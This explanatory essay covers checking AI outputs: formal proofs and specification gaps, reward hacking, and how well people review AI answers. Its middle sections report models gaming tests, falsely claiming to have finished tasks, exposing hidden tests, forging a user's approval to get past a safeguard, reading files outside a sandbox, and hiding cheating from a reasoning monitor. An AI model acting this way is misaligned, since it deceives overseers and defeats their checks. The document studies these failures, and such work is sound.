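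OpenAI released an AI-written disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture on 24 November. Huiberts says in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that she hasn't looked at the proof but believes it because of the Lean certificate. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that no person had verified the proof by 30 November. Kalai (2026) mentions in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that the mathematician Jesús De Loera is planning an online seminar to study the disproof and related results.

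Huiberts could still explain what the result means, because that depends on the theorem, not its proof. She expects little practical effect. An AI told her that the smallest of the shapes has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, and real software doesn't move strictly from corner to corner. It commonly shifts the constraints slightly. Huiberts and her colleagues had already shown that versions of the simplex method that do this run in polynomial time, so the disproof implies that the shifts provably make the method faster.

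The third case shows that readers may learn little about a paper from the machine-checked proof that comes with it. In September OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time, and published both a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the two don't match in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*.

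They illustrate the problem with school algebra. A user wants to prove that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The user wrongly factorises it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0 where the original gives 1, and asks ChatGPT to turn the argument into Lean. ChatGPT finds the right factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returns a valid proof, so Lean certifies the theorem even though the user's argument is still wrong.

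In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma bounds a function using four more derivatives of another function than the bound covers. The corresponding Lean proof uses five, so it establishes a weaker claim in a different way. Bastounis and colleagues don't say that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore stands, but a mathematician who builds on the paper's four-derivative lemma is using something that nobody has checked.

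Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully into a formal language is, in general, even harder than deciding whether a program halts. This result applies to whole texts with any degree of ambiguity, but someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true has to compare just one statement, with its definitions, to what mathematicians mean by it.

Many readers want more from a proof than a guarantee that it is correct. In October OpenAI released 372 results at once, some with Lean certificates. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, on the proof of a conjecture she had worked towards for many years. She found the paper so badly written that it was impossible to read without help from AI.

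### Programs and the specification gap

A machine-checked proof can show that a program meets its specification on every input. But most programs have no formal specification, whereas mathematicians agree on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis even though no one has proved it.

Suppose a company asks an AI for a program that sorts lists of numbers and specifies only that each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and Lean would accept a short, valid proof that it does.

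The company could add that the input and output must contain the same numbers, ignoring how often each appears. The program could still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3, losing one of the 3s. The usual solution is to require that the output be a rearrangement of the input, with each number appearing as often as before. This is enough to determine the output for a list of numbers, but it doesn't limit how long the program can take. If the company sorts customer records by surname, it may also want customers with the same surname to stay in their original order, which the specification doesn't require.

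Testing the specification before anyone writes the program can expose such gaps. For the input 3, 1, 3, the specification should accept 1, 3, 3 and reject the empty list, the list 1, 3 and the list 1, 2, 3. Each wrong output it accepts means a requirement is missing. As with ordinary tests, someone has to think of the wrong outputs to try.

This problem is especially acute for safety requirements, which often specify only what a program must never do. For example, a dosing program that always recommends 0 mg meets the requirement never to exceed the maximum dose, even though it never recommends treatment.

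### How often AI can write verified code

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, measured how often language models could write a program from a formal specification and prove it correct. Their 12,504 specifications covered three languages. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which checks programs written in Rust, and 27% in Lean. Part of the difference comes from the languages, since Dafny passes much of the proof to an automatic solver while Lean requires the model to write more of the steps. On the older, easier task of adding missing proof hints to existing Dafny programs, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

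These percentages are probably much too low for the models of late 2026, which have written Lean proofs for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. But Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that training AI to verify code is significantly harder than training it to prove theorems, and that software is messier than mathematics. Experts can verify a program by hand, but it takes years. Start-ups such as &Truth and larger companies including Anthropic and OpenAI want AI to do it in hours or days.

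The benchmark also supplied the specification, which Metz says someone must write first. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested specification writing separately in *VERINA*, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean. The best model wrote a specification that was both sound and complete for only about half of them. Better models will raise that figure too, but someone still has to check any specification an AI writes. If the same AI writes both the specification and the program, and it misunderstands the request, it can write the wrong specification and then a valid proof that the program meets that specification.

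### Bugs in verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports a search for bugs in three systems that already had proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. The researchers read the code and tested it. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent even when messages go missing or a machine crashes. Such systems are notoriously difficult to program, so they are a good use for proofs.

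"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" found 16 bugs. Some caused servers to crash or return wrong results to users. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the specifications and two were in the verification tools, but the study found none in the verified protocols.

A proof about a distributed system typically relies on assumptions about the network, such as that it never delivers the same message twice. A real network sometimes does, and if the shim fails to remove the duplicate, the system can violate a property that its developers have proved. The researchers concluded that the faulty assumptions involved only a small part of the trusted base, mostly where verified and unverified code met. They built a testing tool for those places, and it could detect 13 of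 the 16 bugs automatically. The proofs therefore worked as intended, and they also helped testers decide where to look for bugs.

The same pattern has led to a dispute. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) describes five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries that CE Labs had partly verified. CE Labs replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code itself. That account comes from one side of the dispute, but both statements can be true because the libraries were only partly verified. Customers still install the whole library, and an attacker can use a flaw in any part of it.

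### What researchers proved about a collision-avoidance system

The ACAS Xu system tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its original version looked up each instruction in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was too large for some aircraft. To imitate the table, engineers trained 45 small neural networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives the distance, direction, heading and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five instructions: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

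In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of these networks that hold for every input in a given range. Each network has 300 units that output their input unless it is negative, in which case they output zero. Once we fix which units output zero, the network is a set of linear equations, and a computer can quickly determine whether any input breaks the property. But there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids trying them all by leaving most units undecided and splitting a unit into its two cases only when necessary.

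One property requires that a network not rate "no turn needed" as the best instruction when another aircraft is straight ahead and coming closer. Reluplex proved this for almost all of the networks. It found inputs that violated some other properties, and in some cases it ran out of time.

The proof ruled out bad instructions for infinitely many situations at once. But the system is meant to prevent collisions, and whether aircraft collide depends on a series of instructions and on how the aircraft move between them. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) looked for collisions while assuming perfect sensors, aircraft that follow every instruction immediately, and an intruder that only flies straight. Even under these generous assumptions, they found cases in which the aircraft collided.

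The properties that Reluplex had proved were still true of the networks, but they did not guarantee that aircraft would avoid collisions. To state that guarantee formally, Bak and Tran had to describe how aircraft move, so their own results depend on how accurate that description is.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose to do this for AI systems in general. Their approach requires three things:

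- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a verifier, which supplies a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, in a form that other people can check.

For an AI that recommends drug doses for children, the world model would describe how a child's body absorbs and removes a drug. The specification could require the drug's concentration in the blood to stay below a harmful level. The proof might then show that, for any dose the AI recommends, the chance of exceeding this level is less than one in a million.

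In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols, and applies to the world only as far as its model of the world is accurate. The dangers that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, depend on biology and human behaviour, which nobody can model in nearly enough detail. Even a perfect model would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions. A proof about a machine's design also doesn't show that a particular machine still matches that design, so somebody would have to keep inspecting the machine.

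Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at Anthropic who also develops software-testing tools, likes formal methods but doubts they can provide this kind of guarantee for advanced AI. He thinks experiments would remain necessary and proofs should extend and complement them.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, both co-authors of the proposal, had set out the optimistic case in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They argue that powerful AI could find the necessary proofs without anyone having to trust it, and could also extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as an ordinary program, which is easier to prove things about. They answer objections like Dickson's by arguing that engineers don't have to model everything, because they can design a system so that a simple proof covers what matters, and use hardware that shuts itself down when it detects tampering.

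Proving that a DNA synthesizer will never produce anything harmful would require a model of how every possible sequence affects living things, and Dickson is right that nobody has one. A model of its electronics and software is realistic, and would be enough to prove that it makes only sequences with a valid digital signature from an approved laboratory. That proof would be worth having because it would stop an AI from ordering a virus directly. But the laboratory would still have to decide, without a proof, which sequences are safe to sign.

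The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many important dangers engineers can block with a narrow rule of this kind. When they need a model of the wider world, the model's reliability limits the guarantee. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of a fatal dose is below one in a million if the world model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something that makes the doses fatal. The proof can then justify only a bound of about 1%. To reduce that 1%, someone has to compare the model with what happens to real children, and the rule of three applies to those observations as to any other track record.

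The best-known programme built on the proposal is Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple set up at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency with £59 million of funding. It aims to test the approach in areas such as electricity grids and clinical trials. Through 2025 its public results were mostly mathematical theory and prototype tools for writing and checking world models. The vericoding benchmark, which Tegmark co-authored, is a more concrete result from supporters of the proposal, but it concerns programs and requires no model of the physical world.

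Research on AI systems that learn their own world models is also at an early stage. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) surveys ways of verifying an AI while it learns. He finds that they require an accurate model in advance, require exact knowledge of how the environment behaves, or don't work for large problems. His example is a delivery robot that has learned to navigate a warehouse using the main corridor. It discovers a shortcut that its world model predicts is safe, but forklifts sometimes use it, and the robot has never seen one there. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such a route as uncertified until the robot has collected enough data about it, and his paper sets out a research agenda for building systems that can do this.

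## What happens when an AI system is optimised to pass the check?

Software tests, unlike a sound proof checker, can accept a wrong program. They still catch many ordinary mistakes, but they give less protection when developers have trained the AI system that writes the program to pass those same tests. This kind of training is now a standard way of building AI systems.

### Training against a checker

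The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers collect tasks that a program can score, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests. They then repeat three steps many times:

1. The model makes several attempts at a task.
2. The checker accepts or rejects each attempt.
3. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that attempts like the accepted ones become more likely and attempts like the rejected ones become less likely.

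Nobody has to show the model how to solve the tasks, which is why Wei's verifier's law links progress in AI to how easily tasks can be checked. But the third step uses only the checker's verdict, so if a wrong attempt passes, training reinforces it just as it would a correct one.

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score from the checker without doing what the checker was meant to measure. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) points out that reward hacking can occur without reinforcement learning, whenever one measure stands in for another. It cites models that learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays partly by recognising which hospital a scan came from, since some hospitals had more pneumonia patients. The models did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

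### Searching until something passes

Even without any training, a generator can get wrong answers past a checker by trying often enough. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, and an AI keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer. The formula for residual error given earlier yields these results:

| Share of attempts that are correct | Average attempts until one passes | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
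|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1% |
| 10% | 9 | 8% |
| 1% | 50 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91 | 91% |
| None | 100 | 100% |

The checker is equally good in every row. On the easy task, correct answers greatly outnumber the wrong ones that pass. When only one attempt in a thousand is correct, the AI will usually find a wrong answer that passes before it finds a correct one.

A fixed miss rate therefore protects least on the hardest tasks. When one attempt in a thousand is correct, a checker can miss only about one wrong answer in 100,000 if it is to keep wrong answers to 1% of those it accepts. Few checkers come close to this standard, but a proof checker can meet it, so an AI can safely search for a proof through any number of failed attempts.

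Training can also raise the miss rate itself. In the fourth row, 0.1% of attempts are correct, about 1% are wrong but accepted, and the rest are wrong and rejected. Suppose each round of training makes every accepted kind of attempt ten times as likely relative to the rejected kinds. After two rounds, 53% of the model's attempts pass, up from 1.1%, but only about 5% are correct. The unchanged checker now accepts about half of the wrong attempts, up from about 1%.

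Training a model to pass a check shifts its wrong outputs towards the ones that pass, so the checker misses a larger share of them. A hospital that tested its checker on an older model's mistakes might find that it missed 1% of them, and would have no reason to suspect that it misses more of the new model's.

The calculation assumes that training reinforces correct answers and lucky ones equally. In practice, a correct method may carry over to more tasks than a fluke. But a trick that works on the checker, such as altering the tests, can carry over to every task with the same checker.

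### How often models cheat

METR is a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, often on software tasks with automatic scoring. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, o3 cheated more than 43 times as often, in over 30% of runs. METR suggests this may be because o3 could see the entire scoring program on RE-Bench, but those tasks may also have been harder.

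In one task, o3 had to write a fast program. Its program skipped the calculation, looked up the answer the scoring system had already worked out, and interfered with the timing. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time, so the problem wasn't that it had misunderstood the task.

Asking o3 not to cheat made little difference. In the figures that Rogero reproduces from METR, o3 planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs with the original prompt, and in the same number when the prompt included a request not to cheat. When told that researchers would use the result to fight Alzheimer's disease, it still planned to cheat in 14 of 20. With so few runs, that difference could easily be chance. METR's human testers could earn money for high scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in this way.

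Other testers have set coding tasks that can be passed only by cheating. These tasks fall in the last row of the table, where every accepted output is wrong and the right response is to report that the task can't be done. According to figures from Anthropic's system card, reproduced in *I Read All 232 Pages of the Opus 4.7 System Card*, Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 each tried to cheat in 45% of cases by default. An instruction against cheating cut the rate to 37.5% for Opus 4.6 and 12.5% for Opus 4.7.

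A model can also stop trying to pass the tests and just report success. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 includes an experiment by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 showed no deception on Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour.

These percentages don't show how often the models cheat in ordinary work, where most tasks have a solution. But Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) observe in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that cheating appears to get worse as tasks get harder. A model may therefore cheat most on the hardest tasks, where a check with a fixed miss rate already gives the least protection.

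The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that METR found this OpenAI model cheated at a higher rate than any other publicly tested model. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete in half of its attempts. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR considered none of the values reliable.

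By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports that the model successfully cheated in training at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. It also made fewer false claims to have completed a task than its predecessors. More capable models don't always cheat more. Rogero found two comparisons in which they generally did, each with one company's models as an exception, and a third in which they cheated less.

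Anthropic also found that some of Fable 5.1's training tasks had accidentally rewarded guessing passwords and other login details. Related cheating then appeared in test environments not used in training. A loophole in one checker can thus affect a model's behaviour on tasks with a different checker. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from later training runs.

Some of this behaviour occurs in real work. At Anthropic, one safeguard required a user's explicit approval before a destructive operation. Fable 5.1 got past it by fabricating a quotation in which the user gave permission. Anthropic's monitoring found such attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it examined. Even at such a low rate, an AI system that performs a million operations a day could do this dozens of times a day.

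### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

A program can pass its tests without cheating and still be unacceptable. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured the gap between passing and being acceptable on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model proposes a patch (a change to the code), and automated tests check whether it solves the problem.

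METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes their projects accept. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the problems, from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. Because reviewers can be fussy or inconsistent, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved 68% of these, so METR measured the AI patches against that figure instead of 100%.

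Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the automated tests. Some rejected patches were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the original problem, which would matter much more in a medical device than awkward style.

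The models had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after comments, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Newer models may also do better. METR found weak signs that the gap was growing over time, but the trend was not statistically significant among models that were the best available when released.

The study shows how much test results can differ from the maintainers' judgement they stand in for. It did not show that training against tests caused this gap, and the patches may contain few deliberate tricks. But a model trained only to pass such tests is not rewarded for meeting a maintainer's other requirements.

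Tests can also reject good work. METR found this for one of 27 problems in a small sample. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. If the correct solution fails during training, the only attempts left to reinforce are those that pass the tests for some reason other than being correct.

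### Hiding and strengthening the check

The simplest remedy is to keep the tests secret. OpenAI does this in Monorepo-Bench, where a model has to make a described change to the company's code and the result is checked with tests the model hasn't seen. A model can't tailor its program to test inputs it doesn't know. o3 cheated much more often when it could see the scoring program, which suggests that secrecy helps.

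But hidden tests are useful only if they stay hidden. Rogero reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to expose a hidden set of tests. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been set. Sometimes the answers are already public. The software company Cursor had an AI review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on another coding benchmark, and the AI reviewer judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from retrieving a known fix. A retrieved fix may work, but it doesn't show that the model could solve a new problem.

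Keeping the checker secret also doesn't prevent wrong answers from passing by luck, and the table's results are the same whether or not the AI has seen the checker. If developers reward a model based on hidden tests, it can still learn from its scores what the tests tend to accept.

Developers can instead strengthen the specification, so that fewer wrong outputs meet it. For the patches that METR studied, this could mean adding tests to check that the rest of the software still works. Rogero finds general agreement that making tests and training environments harder to exploit reduces reward hacking, but more capable models find more ways to cheat. When Qwen's developers blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, their AI agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

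A stronger specification must also accept every correct output, or it will create more of the unfair rejections that OpenAI describes. The remedy works very well where people can write a precise specification, as in mathematics. A maintainer's idea of good code and a pharmacist's idea of a sensible treatment plan are much harder to turn into tests.

### Adding more checkers

Several independent checkers can be far better than one. In the example where one attempt in a thousand is correct, adding a second checker that also accepts 1% of wrong answers reduces the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 91% to 9%. But this assumes that the second checker is no more likely to accept a wrong answer that passed the first than any other wrong answer. If it accepts one in ten of the wrong answers that passed the first, half of the accepted answers are still wrong. Training against both checkers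 makes this worse, because it reinforces the wrong answers that both accept.

Checkers that work in different ways are less likely to share blind spots. METR used two methods to look for cheating by an older Claude model. People inspected suspiciously high scores, and an AI monitor read records of the runs. Together they found five cases. The inspections found three and the monitor found four, so each method missed at least one case that the other caught. There may also have been cases that both missed.

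An AI critic can read far more than people can, including the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. METR built one to look for reward hacking in o3's reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries. METR's staff then read the 15 cases with the highest scores and confirmed that the critic had correctly identified reasoning about cheating. This supports trusting the critic's alarms, but 15 flagged cases can't show how much cheating it missed.

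If developers penalise a model during training whenever such a critic detects cheating, they also train the model to get past the critic. Rogero cites research in which models trained this way learned to hide their intentions in their written reasoning while continuing to cheat. METR recommends using the critic to find loopholes and then repairing the scoring program, without punishing the model. This takes more work, but it keeps the critic useful for detecting cheating.

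Critics also have biases. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, graded records of AI behaviour slightly more leniently when told that Claude had produced them. A critic from another developer may avoid this bias but could still share other weaknesses.

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, accepts that some cheating will happen in training. Anthropic found that models that learned to reward hack also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling a model during training that reward hacking was allowed reduced these other behaviours, since the model was then following instructions when it cheated. Rogero calls inoculation prompting one of the more successful remedies, although it has known gaps and nobody fully understands why it works. It makes the model less dangerous in general but does not make the checker harder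 to fool.

### Keeping some checks out of training

Developers can also reserve some checks and never use them to reward the model. If scores on the training check rise while scores on the reserved check stay flat, the model is probably learning to pass the training check without getting better at the task. The pneumonia models' poor results on unfamiliar scans were a similar warning.

Anthropic applies the idea to its safety assessments, which don't reuse prompts, tools or detailed scenarios from training except where it states otherwise. Even so, outside testers found several recent incidents that Anthropic's internal assessments had missed, including one in which Fable 5.1 read files outside a test's restricted environment. One possible difficulty is that a model may recognise when someone is grading it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 reports that the model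 reasoned about being graded at significant rates and didn't always put this reasoning into words.

A reserved check also loses value each time developers act on its result, because they are then searching for a version that passes, even if they never train the model on the check. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing. If a company retrains the model after every failure and tests 20 unsafe versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, assuming the results are independent.

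A hospital using an AI dosing system could ask pharmacists to review a random sample of doses that the automatic checker had accepted, with extra cases from the most difficult patients. This would measure how often accepted doses are wrong after training has affected both the model and the checker's miss rate. If the pharmacists found no errors in 300 difficult cases, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate in such cases, with 95% confidence, provided they notice every error.

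## How well do people check AI outputs, and do explanations help?

Pharmacists who review an AI's doses are unlikely to notice every error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients, some with planted errors or omissions. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of each kind.

Researchers have tested many ways for an AI to explain its answers, and most have done little to help reviewers tell right answers from wrong ones.

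### Which explanations can people check?

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's recommendation. A path drawn through a maze allows this, since a person can easily see whether it crosses a wall. Researchers have more often studied explanations that list the features that most influenced the AI. Such a list might show that the AI predicted a defendant would reoffend mainly because of his age. A judge who reads it learns something about how the system works but still can't tell whether the defendant will reoffend.

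Highlighting text as an explanation can help people check one AI answer and fail for another. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that confirms it, the reader needs nothing else to check the answer. In another example, the AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. But the review ends by calling the film terrible, so a reader who looks only at the highlights will accept a wrong answer.

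Fok and Weld also imagine an AI that has to say which of a maze's three exits is nearest. They predict that showing a path to the recommended exit would do little to help a person check the answer, since another exit might be nearer, but that showing the shortest paths to all three would help. Even then, the person could easily confirm that the paths are valid, but not that they are the shortest.

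The goal of this research is usually complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Even a poor AI can help achieve this if people can check its answers. Suppose Blake identifies 50% of images correctly and the AI only 10%, but Blake can always tell when the AI is right. By accepting those answers and working out the rest alone, Blake gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% right.

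Fok and Weld compared the theory with 29 combinations of study and task from earlier research. In 21 of them, there was no complementary performance, meaning that people and AI together did not do better than either alone, and Fok and Weld judged that none of the explanations enabled verification. Five clearly showed complementary performance, and only these five had explanations that they judged to enable verification. The other three also showed complementary performance, but they did so even when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing.

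A perfect match is weaker evidence when the people classifying the explanations already know the results. Some of the classifications could reasonably have been different. For instance, Fok and Weld decided that an AI's arguments about a long document did not enable verification in one study, but that interactive arguments did in another study with similar questions.

The second of those studies, by Bowman and colleagues, may not support the theory. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed its data and found that on factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the AI were less likely to answer correctly. They suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answers to the rest. This strategy can produce more correct answers than either the person or the AI alone, even if nobody checks the AI's answers, but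 it no longer outperforms the AI once the AI knows everything the person knows.

### The maze experiments

The best evidence for the theory comes from experiments that changed how hard an answer was to check while keeping the task the same. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five of these, with 731 people. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and had to find the only one they could reach from the start. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw a highlighted path, which crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The researchers measured the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted, which they called overreliance and which is the same as the miss rate.

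In the first experiment, the highlighted path reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no measurable difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. The researchers attribute this to people weighing the effort of checking against the alternatives. Solving a small maze takes little more work than checking a path through it, but in a large maze, checking a path is much easier than finding one.

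In the second experiment, some people got the same path in words, such as "left, left, up, right". They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the path highlighted, and about as many as people who got no explanation. The words were enough to check the answer, but following them was tedious. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, so some of their earlier errors came from not bothering to check.

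Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried turning the path blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong answers. But a program that can mark where a path crosses a wall could also reject the answer without a person's help. People are needed for the checks that nobody has been able to automate, and those rarely involve such a clear sign of error.

### Does adding a person help?

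A human reviewer makes an AI system more accurate only if they correct more errors than they introduce. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a fairly large gain, but they did worse by 0.23 than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

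When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but adding a person made the results worse by 0.54 when the AI was better. The first two rows of the table come from a study that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an illustration. Its two tasks had the same design, and the AI was equally accurate in both. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it.

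The other rows come from more recent experiments with language models. Recchia and colleagues had 192 people discuss difficult questions with an AI they knew was usually right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took the questions on which the AI was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each.

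| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Questions on law, medicine and an invented language | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Questions on which the AI was least confident | 28% | 38% | 38% |

Xu and colleagues found that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of 1,586 questions. Always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have raised accuracy from the AI's 69% to about 78%. Choosing based on how confident each was raised it by only 0.4 points. The AI was GPT-5-mini, which is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so untrained people can probably add even less now.

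Vaccaro and colleagues found in their meta-analysis that explanations made no significant difference, but they recorded only whether people received an explanation, not whether people could use it to check the answer. If Fok and Weld are right, most of those explanations could not have helped.

These averages also count all errors equally, however serious they are. A pharmacist who wrongly changes five harmless doses and stops one fatal dose makes the final decisions less accurate than the AI's alone, but may save a life. Few of the experiments measured the severity of errors.

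### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write out their reasoning, which gives a reviewer more to check than a list of features. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 125 people checked the same kind of solutions to school mathematics problems, presented in several layouts. People who read plain text judged 73.5% of solutions correctly. People who saw a diagram linking each number to the calculations that used it judged 85.6% correctly, and took 58 seconds per problem instead of 65. This supports the theory, because the diagram made the reasoning easier to check without adding to it. But nine-tenths of the solutions in the pool contained an error, so participants had much more reason to be suspicious than most reviewers do.

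Whether explanations help also depends on the type of problem. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) selected questions so that the AI was right 60% of the time. On visual puzzles, where people had to find the missing piece of a pattern, a written explanation helped no more than the AI's answer alone. On logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, people who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right. Those who also saw its explanation got 72.5% right, which was better than the AI.

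People can compare an LSAT argument with the question line by line, which may be why the explanations helped. But Fok and Weld had classified the explanations in an older study of LSAT questions as ones that don't let people verify the answer. When Cohen and colleagues used expert-written explanations from that study, people got only 55.5% right. Knowing only that an answer comes with a written explanation is therefore a poor guide to whether people can check it. Even with the better explanations, people corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors.

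*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how people judge AI answers they can't check. High school graduates saw science problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam, with AI answers that were right half the time. Without an explanation, they accepted 61% of the correct answers and 53% of the wrong ones. When they could read the AI's full reasoning, they accepted 76% and 55%. With an explanation that argued only for the answer, they accepted 75% and 58%, and with one that argued both for and against it, they accepted 68% and 47%.

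Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The evidence for this is weaker than they suggest, because acceptance rose mainly for correct answers. Acceptance of wrong answers differed by only five or six points, which could easily be chance with about 100 judgements behind each percentage. People accepted around half of the wrong answers whatever they read, and this result is more certain.

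### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an example from medicine, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists, all qualified to rate mammograms without help, to rate them with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

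Reviewers also do worse when errors are rare. In visual search, people miss a much larger share of targets when few images contain one, an effect that *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes as hard to reduce. It affects even trained radiologists and airport baggage screeners. In both fields, well below 1% of cases contain a target, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Attention also tends to decline over a long session, especially when there is seldom anything to respond to.

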